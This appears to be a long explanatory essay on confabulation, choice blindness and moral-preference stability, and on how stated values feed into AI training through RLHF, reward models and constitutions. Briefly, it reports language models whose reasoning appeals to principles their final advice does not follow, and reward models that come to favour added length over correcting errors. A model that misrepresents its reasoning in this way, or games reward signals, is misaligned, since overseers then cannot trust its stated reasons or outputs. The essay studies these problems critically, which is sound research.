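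Participants had already given that first verdict when the statement beside it changed, so the reversal affected only what came afterwards. The timing of the swap therefore matters. Wu, for instance, has tried the trick on people who compare AI answers. Researchers could also use swaps to test opinions one at a time. Hall's group proposes changing answers by different amounts to find the smallest change that a person notices. The group expects that people would overlook changes to some things they say matter and reject changes to others they say don't.

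## Whether stable values lie behind the stated ones

Moral dumbfounding suggests that firm intuitions lie behind people's moral judgments, since most people who condemned Julie and Mark kept to their verdict even when their reasons failed. Choice blindness suggests the opposite. People in the Swedish moral survey accepted about half of the reversed answers, which, as Hall and colleagues point out, should have felt wrong to anyone with a firm gut feeling.

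The findings conflict partly because the experimenters challenged different things. The dumbfounding interviewer challenged people's reasons, and they knew throughout which verdict was theirs. The choice blindness survey falsified the record of their verdict and left them free to find reasons for whatever it showed. In both cases, people defended the answer they believed they had given. This is weak evidence of stable values, because someone may defend an answer just to be consistent. The topics also differed, as the interview asked about incest, which hardly anyone defends.

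### Hidden, improvised or made

One explanation is that people have stable values but can't observe them. Muehlhauser and Helm speculated about a hidden utility function of this kind. On this view, each answer is an inexact measurement of a fixed value, like a reading from an imprecise bathroom scale. People who accept a reversed answer are mistaken about their value, but they still hold it. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in the altered answers they accepted, which could be weak evidence of such a value.

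A more radical answer is that no stable values lie behind the stated ones. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater defends this view in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), where he argues that people improvise their beliefs and desires from moment to moment, guided by what they have said and done before. Paul Slovic came to a similar view of preferences through experiments on gambling. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. No single ranking of the two bets could produce both answers. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference change through choice*, joke that stable preferences are safe only in cases like the choice between cake and death in a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

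People may also partly create their values by giving reasons. A woman who opposes surveillance may have felt only a vague unease until somebody asked her why. Once she has cited privacy, she may notice privacy in other situations and begin to act on it. Privacy is then a real value of hers, even though it did not produce her first answer.

People who improvise their answers may still have stable values, because they could work out a moral verdict afresh each time and always reach the same one. Similarly, few people remember the sum of 17 and 28, but those who work it out get 45 every time. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that we learn little about an attitude's stability from knowing whether a person created it on the spot or retrieved it from memory. To measure stability, researchers have to ask the same question again.

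### How often people change their moral verdicts

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to decide repeatedly over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In each of up to ten sessions, participants judged 60 pairs of fictional patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six pairs appeared in every session, in a different layout to make them harder to recognise. The researchers meant three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. They excluded people who had answered fewer than half of the questions, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, where the six pairs appeared twice per session.

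In the second study, people picked their usual patient at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs. For the divisive pairs, the averages were between 86% and 88%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Most people were far from choosing at random, which would give a score of about 59% over 20 presentations because random choices rarely split exactly evenly. But a person who picks her usual patient 86% of the time will, if asked twice about the same pair, give different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A researcher who asks her only once has a 14% chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

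Haste does not seem to explain these changes. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer on a divisive pair, in one case averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, much as Morris and colleagues did for homes, and used the weights to score every patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the less stable that person's answer tended to be. Someone whose values are stable but nearly balanced would behave this way, and so would someone who doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney. However, the researchers estimated the weights from choices that included the repeated pairs, so anyone who wavered over a pair would tend to get similar scores for it, which may partly explain the link.

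They also examined whether people's overall way of deciding changed between sessions. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's choices, then checked how often two models of the same person would give the kidney to the same patient, across every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they ran the same check on models of different people and on models of a simulated participant who always followed a fixed list of rules.

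| Models compared | Average agreement, first study | Average agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Boerstler and colleagues' comparison understates how much people agree with themselves. They report that people agree with themselves only about six percentage points more than with a stranger, which they call surprising. But they trained each model on all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, and on only one session when comparing a person with herself, which made those models less accurate. Even the simulated rule-follower, who never changed a decision, lost more than 11 points this way. People scored seven to nine points below the rule-follower, which is better evidence that their decisions really varied.

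Participants' choices still follow a personal pattern. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used kidney-allocation decisions gathered over two weeks, reports that models of individuals predicted choices better than a group model did.

Kidney allocation might be unusually hard, so it helps to compare other moral questions. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, gave people the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In each, someone could sacrifice one person to save five. People's verdicts were about as stable as their answers to two standard questionnaires on morality, although Rehren had expected them to be less stable because the dilemmas are difficult by design. Boerstler and colleagues cite later work by Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer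 on whether the person should make the sacrifice.

People may change a verdict for a good reason. Rehren argued that if so, the new verdict should usually last, so people who changed their answer in the second week should keep the new one in the third. People who score high on a test of open-minded thinking should also change their answers more often. The results did not support this explanation. Much of the change therefore looks like wavering, which could occur either because each answer is a noisy measure of a stable value or because people make up a new answer each time from similar considerations.

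These studies rule out the extreme view that people will say anything when asked a moral question. They can't show that people would give the same answer to a different version of the question, because Boerstler's group changed only the layout and Rehren repeated the dilemmas. Someone whose view of a treatment depends on whether she hears about survival or deaths could give the same answer for years if the wording stayed the same.

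### Coming to prefer what one never chose

If people partly make their values by explaining themselves, giving an explanation should change what they prefer later. This is hard to test. Psychologists long believed that choosing something makes people like it more, based on an experiment in which people rate some paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate all the paintings again. On average, the rating of the chosen painting rises and that of the rejected one falls.

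People often rate an item higher after choosing it and rate the one they rejected lower. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this doesn't prove the choice changed their preferences. They had some people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart, although the choice came too late to cause it. To see why, suppose a woman likes one painting at 7 and another at 6, but happens to rate both at 6.5 the first time. When asked to choose, she will probably pick the one she likes more, and her next ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 6. Choosing would seem to have raised one rating and lowered the other, even though her liking for the paintings never changed.

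A secret swap avoids the problem, because the experimenter decides which option the person believes she chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people and then had them choose between the same pairs of faces again. When there had been no swap, people picked the same face the second time in 93.3% of cases. After a swap, they did so in 56.6% of cases overall. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so more often than not they chose the face they had originally turned down.

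Participants might have come to like the rejected face just because they had looked at it for longer. In a second experiment, the researchers openly gave some people the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, and 78% still chose their original face afterwards, compared with about 62% of people whose choice had been secretly swapped. The difference was only just significant, but it suggests that looking was not the whole cause. Among people who looked at the face they had chosen without having to explain their choice, 88% picked it again, so most of them evidently had a preference that didn't depend on explaining it.

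Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell whether people's preferences changed because they believed they had made the choice or because they had also explained it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 Swedish policy proposals, such as free homework help for all pupils, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out each statement and say where they stood, while the others also had to explain why. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week, before being told that their answers had been altered.

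Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. The table shows how far their later ratings shifted towards the false answer in the two experiments, which had 140 and 232 participants.

| Comparison | Experiment | Shift minutes later | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered answers with unaltered ones | First | 12.8 points | 4.6 points |
| | Second | 12.1 points | 7.3 points |
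| Altered answers that people accepted with those they corrected | First | 21.6 points | 13.3 points |
| | Second | 20.9 points | 13.8 points |

Comparing altered answers with unaltered ones is a fairer way to measure the trick's effect, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. By that measure, a false record moved people by about 12 points out of 100 at first and by five to seven after a week. The larger shifts get more attention, but they measure the effect less cleanly, because people decided for themselves which answers to correct and had been less confident from the start about the ones they let pass.

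Some of these changes reversed an opinion. When people had accepted an altered answer, their view a week later was on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. But views also switched sides for 12% and 17% of the unaltered answers.

The shift faded, and this is as informative as the shift itself. If people had relied only on their latest answer, they would have had no reason to drift back towards a position that the tablet had overwritten. They may have remembered their first answer, or the same considerations may have persuaded them again. Strandberg and colleagues report that in an earlier study with faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the change had disappeared entirely after a week.

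The evidence that giving reasons strengthens the change in opinion is weaker. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who explained it shifted about ten points further, and in his dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg describes this kind of reasoning as an important part of the process. But when the researchers counted all altered answers, including the ones people corrected, explaining added only about three points, which was not significant in either experiment. People who had to explain also corrected somewhat more answers, so those who still accepted one may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Talking for longer about an accepted answer made no difference. It is fairly clear that people can come to hold an opinion because they believe they already hold it, but less clear that the reasons they give entrench it.

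### Why people might adopt their own rationalizations

Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, suggests that it is useful for people to invent reasons for their actions and then come to believe them. Instinct, habit and social norms guide people's actions alongside reasoning, and they can carry good information in a form that people can't reason with. Cushman cites research on Fiji, where food taboos protect people from toxins in fish. Suppose a pregnant woman there avoids a certain fish only out of custom. If she asks herself why, she may conclude that the fish must be dangerous and that she wants to protect her baby.

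Her explanation is false as an account of why she acted, since she was following a custom. But the belief about the fish is true, and now that she has put it into words, she can use it to warn a visitor or be careful with a similar fish that the custom doesn't cover. In Cushman's theory, a person acts, then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and then adopts them. He calls this a useful fiction. We make the same kind of inference when we use other people's actions to work out what they want.

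In replies to Cushman, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argued that rationalization is rare and ordinary reasoning much more common. Jake Quilty-Dunn agreed that rationalization can be useful but thought it irrational and self-serving, a way for people to keep a good opinion of themselves. Morality poses a further problem, because the theory depends on the original behaviour containing something worth knowing. A landlord who turns away foreign tenants out of habit may conclude that he cares about quiet neighbours, which gives his prejudice a respectable justification. The woman's conclusion about the fish is true or false whatever she thinks, but it is much less clear what would show that the landlord had inferred the wrong value from his behaviour.

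This theory can explain choice blindness. If people learn what they want partly from what they have done, someone who receives a false record of what she did will learn the wrong thing. The reversed answers are such a record, and she trusts that they are her own. Hall and colleagues add that participants use their powers of argument to persuade themselves, without anyone else trying to persuade them.

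Some philosophers think this discussion gives too much importance to whether a stated reason is an accurate report. According to Victoria McGeer, people who say what they believe or want are also committing themselves to live up to it. Suppose a woman says she opposes surveillance because of privacy, and a friend later catches her going through her son's phone. The friend can ask how the two fit together, and she will have to stop, explain why her son is an exception, or admit that privacy matters less to her than she claimed. She would be under no such pressure if she had said only that surveillance felt wrong. Lisa Bortolotti likewise argues that confabulation has benefits as well as drawbacks, partly because people who offer reasons, even badly founded ones, can discuss them with others.

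On this account, a stated value can become true after someone states it. But people can commit to a mistake as easily as to a conviction. A week later, some of the Swedish students still held opinions that had come from the tablet rather than from them, and a friend who held them to those opinions would have reinforced the mistake.

### What caused a choice and what a person values

Position swayed Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers when they chose between identical stockings, but nobody values a pair for being on the right. It is hard to imagine a shopper complaining that she had been given an identical pair from the left. If she said she chose her pair for its quality, she may have been wrong about what moved her, but she was still right that she wants quality in stockings.

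An explanation like hers contains two claims: that quality led her to choose this pair, and that quality is a good reason to choose stockings. The experiments on confabulation test only the first claim. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that when people confabulate, they are mostly trying to justify their attitude, and that we misunderstand them if we think they are reporting its causes. If she is right, it is unsurprising that such explanations get the causes wrong.

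An explanation of a moral verdict can also misreport the cause and still state a value the person holds, or report the cause correctly without stating such a value. Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotised students condemned Dan because of a trigger word, though none of them can have thought that a word makes someone a worse person. The student who accused him of being up to something was wrong about Dan but was probably expressing a real objection to scheming. In the trolley studies, some people correctly identified physical contact as a cause of their verdicts but rejected it as a moral reason.

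This invalidates an important step in the argument that AI developers miss people's values because they learn rationalizations. The man who condemned his neighbour for reading her daughter's diary may have been moved by dislike and still care about trust. If a developer recorded "trust" as his reason, that would explain the verdict poorly but might be a good guide to what he wants. A complete record of what caused his verdicts would include his dislike of the neighbour, his tiredness and the order of the questions.

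An embarrassing cause of someone's behaviour can still be something the person values. A landlord might sincerely deny that he has anything against foreigners while turning them away for thirty years. His prejudice guides much of his conduct, whereas a shopper's preference for the right-hand side makes no difference to anything else she does. His present denial doesn't show whether he would still stand by the prejudice if he saw clearly what he was doing, which is a question about his idealised values.

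We also learn less from a true stated value than we might expect. Almost anyone would give quality as a reason for choosing stockings, but people differ more in how they weigh such reasons against each other. In the kidney studies, two participants could both care about waiting time and years of life gained, yet choose different patients because they disagreed about which matters more. So even when a false explanation names something the person really values, we may not learn what she would give up for it.

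People's statements also often fail to predict what they do, a problem that Hall and colleagues note psychologists have long struggled with. But one lapse is weak evidence that someone lacks a value, since people break promises they care about keeping. The man who spoke up for privacy might read his son's messages one night when the boy is late home, then feel ashamed and confess in the morning. His shame and confession would show that he values privacy, even though he didn't act on that value at the time. A person may also never have had occasion to act on a stated value, as when someone who has always lived in peace says he values courage.

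The case is different if he regularly opens his wife's letters and his colleagues' notes, feels no discomfort, offers no excuse, and doesn't mind when others do the same to him. Then the only evidence that he values privacy is that he says so, and anyone who relied on that statement to predict his verdicts or act on his behalf would make mistakes. But if his wife reminds him of what he said about the neighbour and he then leaves the next letter unopened, he has begun to act on what he said.

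## Where stated values enter AI training, and what is learned from them

AI developers rarely observe people long enough to see whether they act on the values they state, as a wife can see whether her husband stops opening her letters after he has spoken up for privacy. Much of what developers teach a system about people's values comes from clicks, scores and short texts that people produced in a few minutes. Whether these records contain rationalizations depends on what the developers asked for and how much of each reply they kept.

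### What people supply and what developers keep

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists six kinds of feedback. A person can rate a piece of behaviour, compare two, demonstrate a good one, correct a bad one, describe which features are desirable, or say which of two features is better. The researchers generated all six with a computer system that already performed the task well, so their results can't show how often people misdescribe their own criteria. The table covers the forms that matter most for language models, including two the paper doesn't list, moral judgments and written principles.

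| Form | What the person supplies | What the developer keeps | How the objection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A choice between two answers | The choice | The reason is missing, and the person may have formed the preference while choosing |
| Rating | A position on a scale | A number | The reason is missing, and the scale can influence the number |
| Demonstration or correction | A written or rewritten answer | The whole text | Any justification in the text may be post-hoc |
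| Explanation | An account of why one answer is better | Often nothing, sometimes the text | The person may report the wrong reason |
| Moral judgment | A verdict on a described act | The verdict | The reason is missing, and the person may have formed the verdict on the spot |
| Principle | A general rule for the system | The rule, as a model interprets it | The rule may not match its author's verdicts on particular cases |

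Developers often begin by training the language model on demonstrations, which are good answers that people have written to sample requests. A good answer to a moral question usually contains an argument as well as a verdict. If the writer reached the verdict by intuition and then looked for an argument, the model learns to produce the same kind of argument. Rationalizations enter training most directly at this stage, because nothing distinguishes them from the rest of the text the model learns to imitate.

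In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI trained an early system, Delphi, on a large collection of short moral judgments that crowdworkers had written about everyday situations. When a user described a new situation, Delphi returned a brief verdict such as "it's rude". The judgments did not show how the crowdworkers had reached them, so someone with a careful argument against what Julie and Mark did and someone who just knew it was wrong would have produced the same training example.

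### How clicks become scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula predicts that people will choose A half of the time if the scores are equal, about 73% of the time if A leads by 1, and about 88% of the time if A leads by 2. Developers use the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model until its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

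Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. An annotator who finds both answers offensive still has to choose one, and her choice doesn't record that she wanted to reject both.

The formula also assumes that something fixed lies behind people's answers. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people picked their usual patient about 86% of the time on a hard pair. The formula would represent this as a lead of 1.8 for that patient and treat the other answers as noise. It has no term for the question's wording or layout, so any effect these had on the choice becomes part of the score. The third reading of the objection, that people form preferences while answering, affects comparisons in this way. Wu secretly swapped annotators' choices to test how firmly they held them.

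The second reading, that people report the wrong reasons, hardly affects comparisons, because developers usually don't ask annotators for reasons. Not knowing the reasons can still cause harm. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features of answers that predict which one annotators choose. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability had been irrelevant to what the user wanted. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down answers that emphasise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

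Asking which features mattered would prevent some of these mistakes. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone choosing between mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight. If she says she prefers one for its colour and shape, the developer can also infer that she probably doesn't care about weight, which the developer couldn't learn from her choice alone. But this inference makes a false explanation more misleading. A developer who trusted Ben's account of how he chose a home would overestimate the importance of kitchens and also conclude that size hardly mattered.

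Some of the Community Alignment annotators did explain their choices, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the main differences they had found between the two answers. The explanation matched at least one of those differences in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted random features that did not distinguish the answers. So the explanations often described real differences, but that doesn't show that those differences decided the choice, since someone who chose on a hunch and then looked for a reason would also mention a real difference.

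Ratings keep more information than comparisons, but they can also reflect the design of the rating form. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The scores bunched at 1, 50 and 100, and the slider started at 50. Some people who scored an answer 50 may have found it mediocre, while others may not have bothered to move the slider.

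### Principles and the people who write them

A developer can write down what makes an answer good instead of collecting thousands of choices from annotators. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for this in 2022 called Constitutional AI. The developer gives a model a list of principles, known as a *constitution*. The model drafts an answer, generates a criticism based on one of the principles, and rewrites the answer. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model uses the principles to pick the better answer from each pair, and these picks replace annotators' choices in training the reward model.

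In this method, a model judges cases using a rule that people supply. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that principles can be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves the model room to interpret them. When a principle doesn't settle a case, as privacy didn't in the diary example, the model will rely on whatever it learned earlier, possibly from annotators' choices.

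Who wrote a constitution also affects how far the psychology of self-report applies to it. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and credits three other people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. It describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible answers and answers that fit its values.

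The experiments on confabulation tested how people explain their earlier choices, so they don't count directly against a document in which a company states its intentions. The people who wrote it may still endorse principles they would abandon in particular cases. Claude models also contributed to the document, and because earlier training influenced what they wrote, the origin of its principles is harder to trace.

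*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an attempt to base a constitution on the public's views. The researchers collected preferences on Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote on one another's, and combined them into principles for training a language model. Polis doesn't let people reply to a statement, so the researchers had people's stated values and votes, but not the reasons for them.

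OpenAI collected people's reasons for ranking answers as they did, in a project on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so changing it can affect what developers reward. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. Each read between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. They also wrote their own criteria for judging the answers.

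OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the document's wording.

The team tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the first, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, suggested changes, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the material and drafted changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The first method could discard a reason that did not help predict rankings. The second had no such check, so a plausible reason that many people gave could support a change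 even if it had not influenced how they ranked the answers.

However, the researcher's method could pick up things that the automated one missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI admits that it did not show participants its final proposals, and that the only way to be sure of their views would be to ask them. An interviewer can do this during the conversation. The participants supplied evidence for the new principles but did not write them, and OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt after an internal review. It rejected or postponed some on grounds of principle or feasibility.

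In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, collected criteria from a crowd and used them to score answers. The scores predicted human rankings that had not been used to produce them. This is evidence that the criteria people state are related to their choices. It is weaker evidence that people know their *own* criteria, because Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could also predict judgments from shared assumptions about what influences people. A stricter test would be whether a person's criteria predict that person's rankings better than a stranger's criteria do.

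### What annotators say they want and what they choose

Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how important it was that a language model be factual, safe, creative and so on. Participants then chose a topic and scored replies from up to four models. After each conversation, they rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice of the best model. These ratings correlated only weakly with the general priorities they had stated at the start.

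The researchers suggest several explanations. People may find it hard to say in the abstract what they want, or may give the answer they think is expected. Someone who cares about safety may have thought none of the replies was safe, or may have talked about something harmless. Others may have found a provocative model interesting for once. Only some of these explanations would mean that people misstated their values.

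The correlation would be hard to interpret even without these possibilities. Participants rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, and correlations tend to be weak when people differ so little. The later ratings are also self-reports, and could be as mistaken as the shoppers' explanations of why they chose their stockings. The study found a gap between two kinds of statement, so researchers still have to analyse people's choices to find out what those choices reward.

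Findeis and colleagues do this by running Constitutional AI in reverse. They show a language model two answers and the annotator's choice, and have it propose rules that could explain the choice. They then test how often each rule matches the annotator's choice. One rule was to choose whichever answer is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Where it applied, it matched 57.1% of choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% of choices in PRISM, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

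The PRISM figure is surprising because Kirk's group had told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing people. Several participants had also said they wanted short or concise answers. They may not be the ones who chose the longer answers, and among such brief replies, "overly lengthy" can only mean somewhat longer than the alternative. The preference for lists was stronger. A rule of always choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 71.6% of the choices to which it applied, but it applied to fewer than a fifth of all PRISM choices.

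Findeis and colleagues stress that a rule can match people's choices without being the reason for them. People may choose longer answers, for instance, because they contain more information. Several sets of rules might also fit the same choices equally well. Even so, as Movva and colleagues note about their own results, a reward model can learn any feature that predicts choices, whether or not that feature caused them.

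Movva's group trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, rather than starting with a list of rules. A language model then described each difference in words, and the group estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length. Across seven datasets, predictions based on these differences improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did, leaving the rest of what the reward model had learned unexplained.

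Some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. In the Anthropic data, annotators also tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty. They may have wanted more helpful answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise any admission of doubt. The reversals show that a developer who merges the datasets would be averaging choices that people made for different purposes. This doesn't mean that people make up their preferences on the spot, since different people took part in different settings, and the same person might enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike it in a reply about a medical problem.

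### When a statement is the better guide

Findeis's group cites research in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatically correct answers over truthful ones. Few of those annotators would probably have said that they valued assertiveness more than truth. A reward model can learn from this gap between what people say they value and what they choose.

Suppose that annotators say they want accurate answers and don't care about length. In 1,000 pairs, the answers are equally long but one contains a factual error, and annotators choose the accurate one 731 times. In another 1,000 pairs, both answers are accurate but one is 100 words longer, and annotators choose the longer one 574 times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in score between two answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. The accurate answer therefore scores about 1.0 higher than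 the one with the error, which is ln(731/269), and the longer answer scores about 0.3 higher than the shorter one, which is ln(574/426).

A simple reward model might therefore add 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for every 100 words beyond the first 100. The table compares its scores with the written principle "Prefer the accurate answer, whatever its length".

| Answer | Score learned from the clicks | Result under the principle |
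|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 100 words | 1.0 | Preferred |
| Accurate, 500 words | 2.2 | Preferred |
| One error, 100 words | 0.0 | Rejected |
| One error, 500 words | 1.2 | Rejected |

The long answer with an error now scores higher than the short accurate one. The formula predicts that annotators would prefer it 55% of the time, though no annotator made that choice. A language model trained on these scores would raise its score more by adding 400 words than by correcting the error, and adding words is usually easier. Real reward models may not keep rewarding length at the same rate, but developers can't assume that they will stop rewarding it where annotators would.

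The clicks also don't show why annotators chose the inaccurate answer 269 times. They may have cared about the error but failed to notice it, and the reward model treats an error they missed the same as one they were willing to accept. The annotators' statement that they want accuracy doesn't depend on whether they noticed the error, and most of them would presumably choose the short answer if somebody pointed the error out. Here the written principle is a better guide to what they want than their clicks are, even if it explains those clicks poorly.

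The principle would be a worse guide if the longer answers contained details that annotators found useful. Then people who sincerely said that length didn't matter would have been right about length, but a system that ignored their choices would miss the value of the details. Some evidence suggests that annotators don't reward words for their own sake. In the data from Findeis and colleagues, the rule of choosing the vaguer answer matched only about 27% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena and 26% in PRISM. A developer could test this directly by offering annotators pairs of answers in which the extra words add no information. Unlike the principle, the choices also provide an estimate of how much accuracy matters compared with other qualities.

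Developers sometimes override people's choices without knowing what values those people would state if asked. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning the user's vote by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs of answers before training a reward model. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other tests did not fall. The correction is useful for anyone who wants a safer system, but nobody had asked the voters how an AI should answer such requests from strangers. We therefore don't know whether it brought the data closer to the voters' values or replaced those values with the researchers' own.

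### Models that endorse a value and do not act on it

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether the advice language models give matches the values they endorse. The researchers assembled 4,941 requests for advice about personal, moral and political problems. For each request, a model stated whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The model then wrote its advice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. The researchers used other language models to identify which values the advice supported or opposed.

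They scored the match between the stated values and the advice from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for the 500 requests on which they compared all four models.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

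All four models did better than chance, but reasoning first made the match worse for three of them. Rakshit and colleagues call this *pseudo-deliberation*, reasoning that appeals to principles the final answer doesn't follow. For example, GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation, but its advice left them out. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have taught the model to prefer socially acceptable answers, though they did not test this.

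They also tried to correct the mismatch in GPT-4o. Revising the reasoning before the model wrote its advice barely helped, raising the score from 0.432 to 0.444 at best. Checking the finished advice against the stated values and rewriting it raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577. The same software guided the rewriting and measured the improvement, which could have inflated the result. But human judges who didn't know which version was which also thought the rewritten advice matched the stated values better in about two thirds of cases, excluding ties.

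Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The questionnaire named all ten values, but short advice can discuss only a few. The researchers counted any value the advice didn't mention as neutral. A model could endorse benevolence, give sensible advice about a tenancy agreement without mentioning benevolence, and lose points even though nothing in the advice was unkind. This might also explain some of the drop after reasoning, if the model discussed a value in its reasoning and didn't repeat it in the advice.

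The study also can't show whether Constitutional AI works, because it compared each model's questionnaire answers with the same model's advice and did not train any model on people's statements of their values. It does give developers a reason not to rely on a model's ability to state the right principles. Anthropic's method doesn't rely on this alone, since its training data includes answers and rankings as well as material about the constitution. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model only on statements of a principle and another on answers that follow it, then compare their advice on problems that were in neither copy's training data.

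## Choice blindness tested on people who label AI answers

Developers train reward models on clicks that annotators usually make once, on texts they have never seen before. Wu ran three experiments to test how far developers can trust those clicks. In the first, Wu secretly swapped annotators' choices. In the second, Wu falsely told AI models acting as annotators that they had chosen the other answer. In the third, Wu trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Wu concludes from these experiments that the way developers ask for preferences shapes what RLHF learns.

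### Swapped answers on an annotation page

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. For each of 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, participants read a short conversation with the two possible answers side by side and clicked the better one. After ten of the pairs, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and participants had to write why they had chosen it. Four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected.

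Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. People had noticed 13% of the swaps in the original card trick with faces, and between a third and a half of the reversals in the Swedish moral survey. Wu puts the true share of missed swaps between 86% and 94%, but that range assumes the 200 swaps were independent. Each person contributed four, and all 18 detections came from just 11 people, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

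Wu also defined noticing strictly. Two AI raters read each explanation and counted a detection only if the person wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen. Someone who merely complained that the answer was poor counted as having missed the swap. The raters agreed on every case, so the coding is probably reliable, but it measures how many people objected rather than how many noticed. Grassi and colleagues found that some people who never object can later identify most of the swaps. Paid online workers have an extra reason to keep quiet, because they depend on researchers to approve their work.

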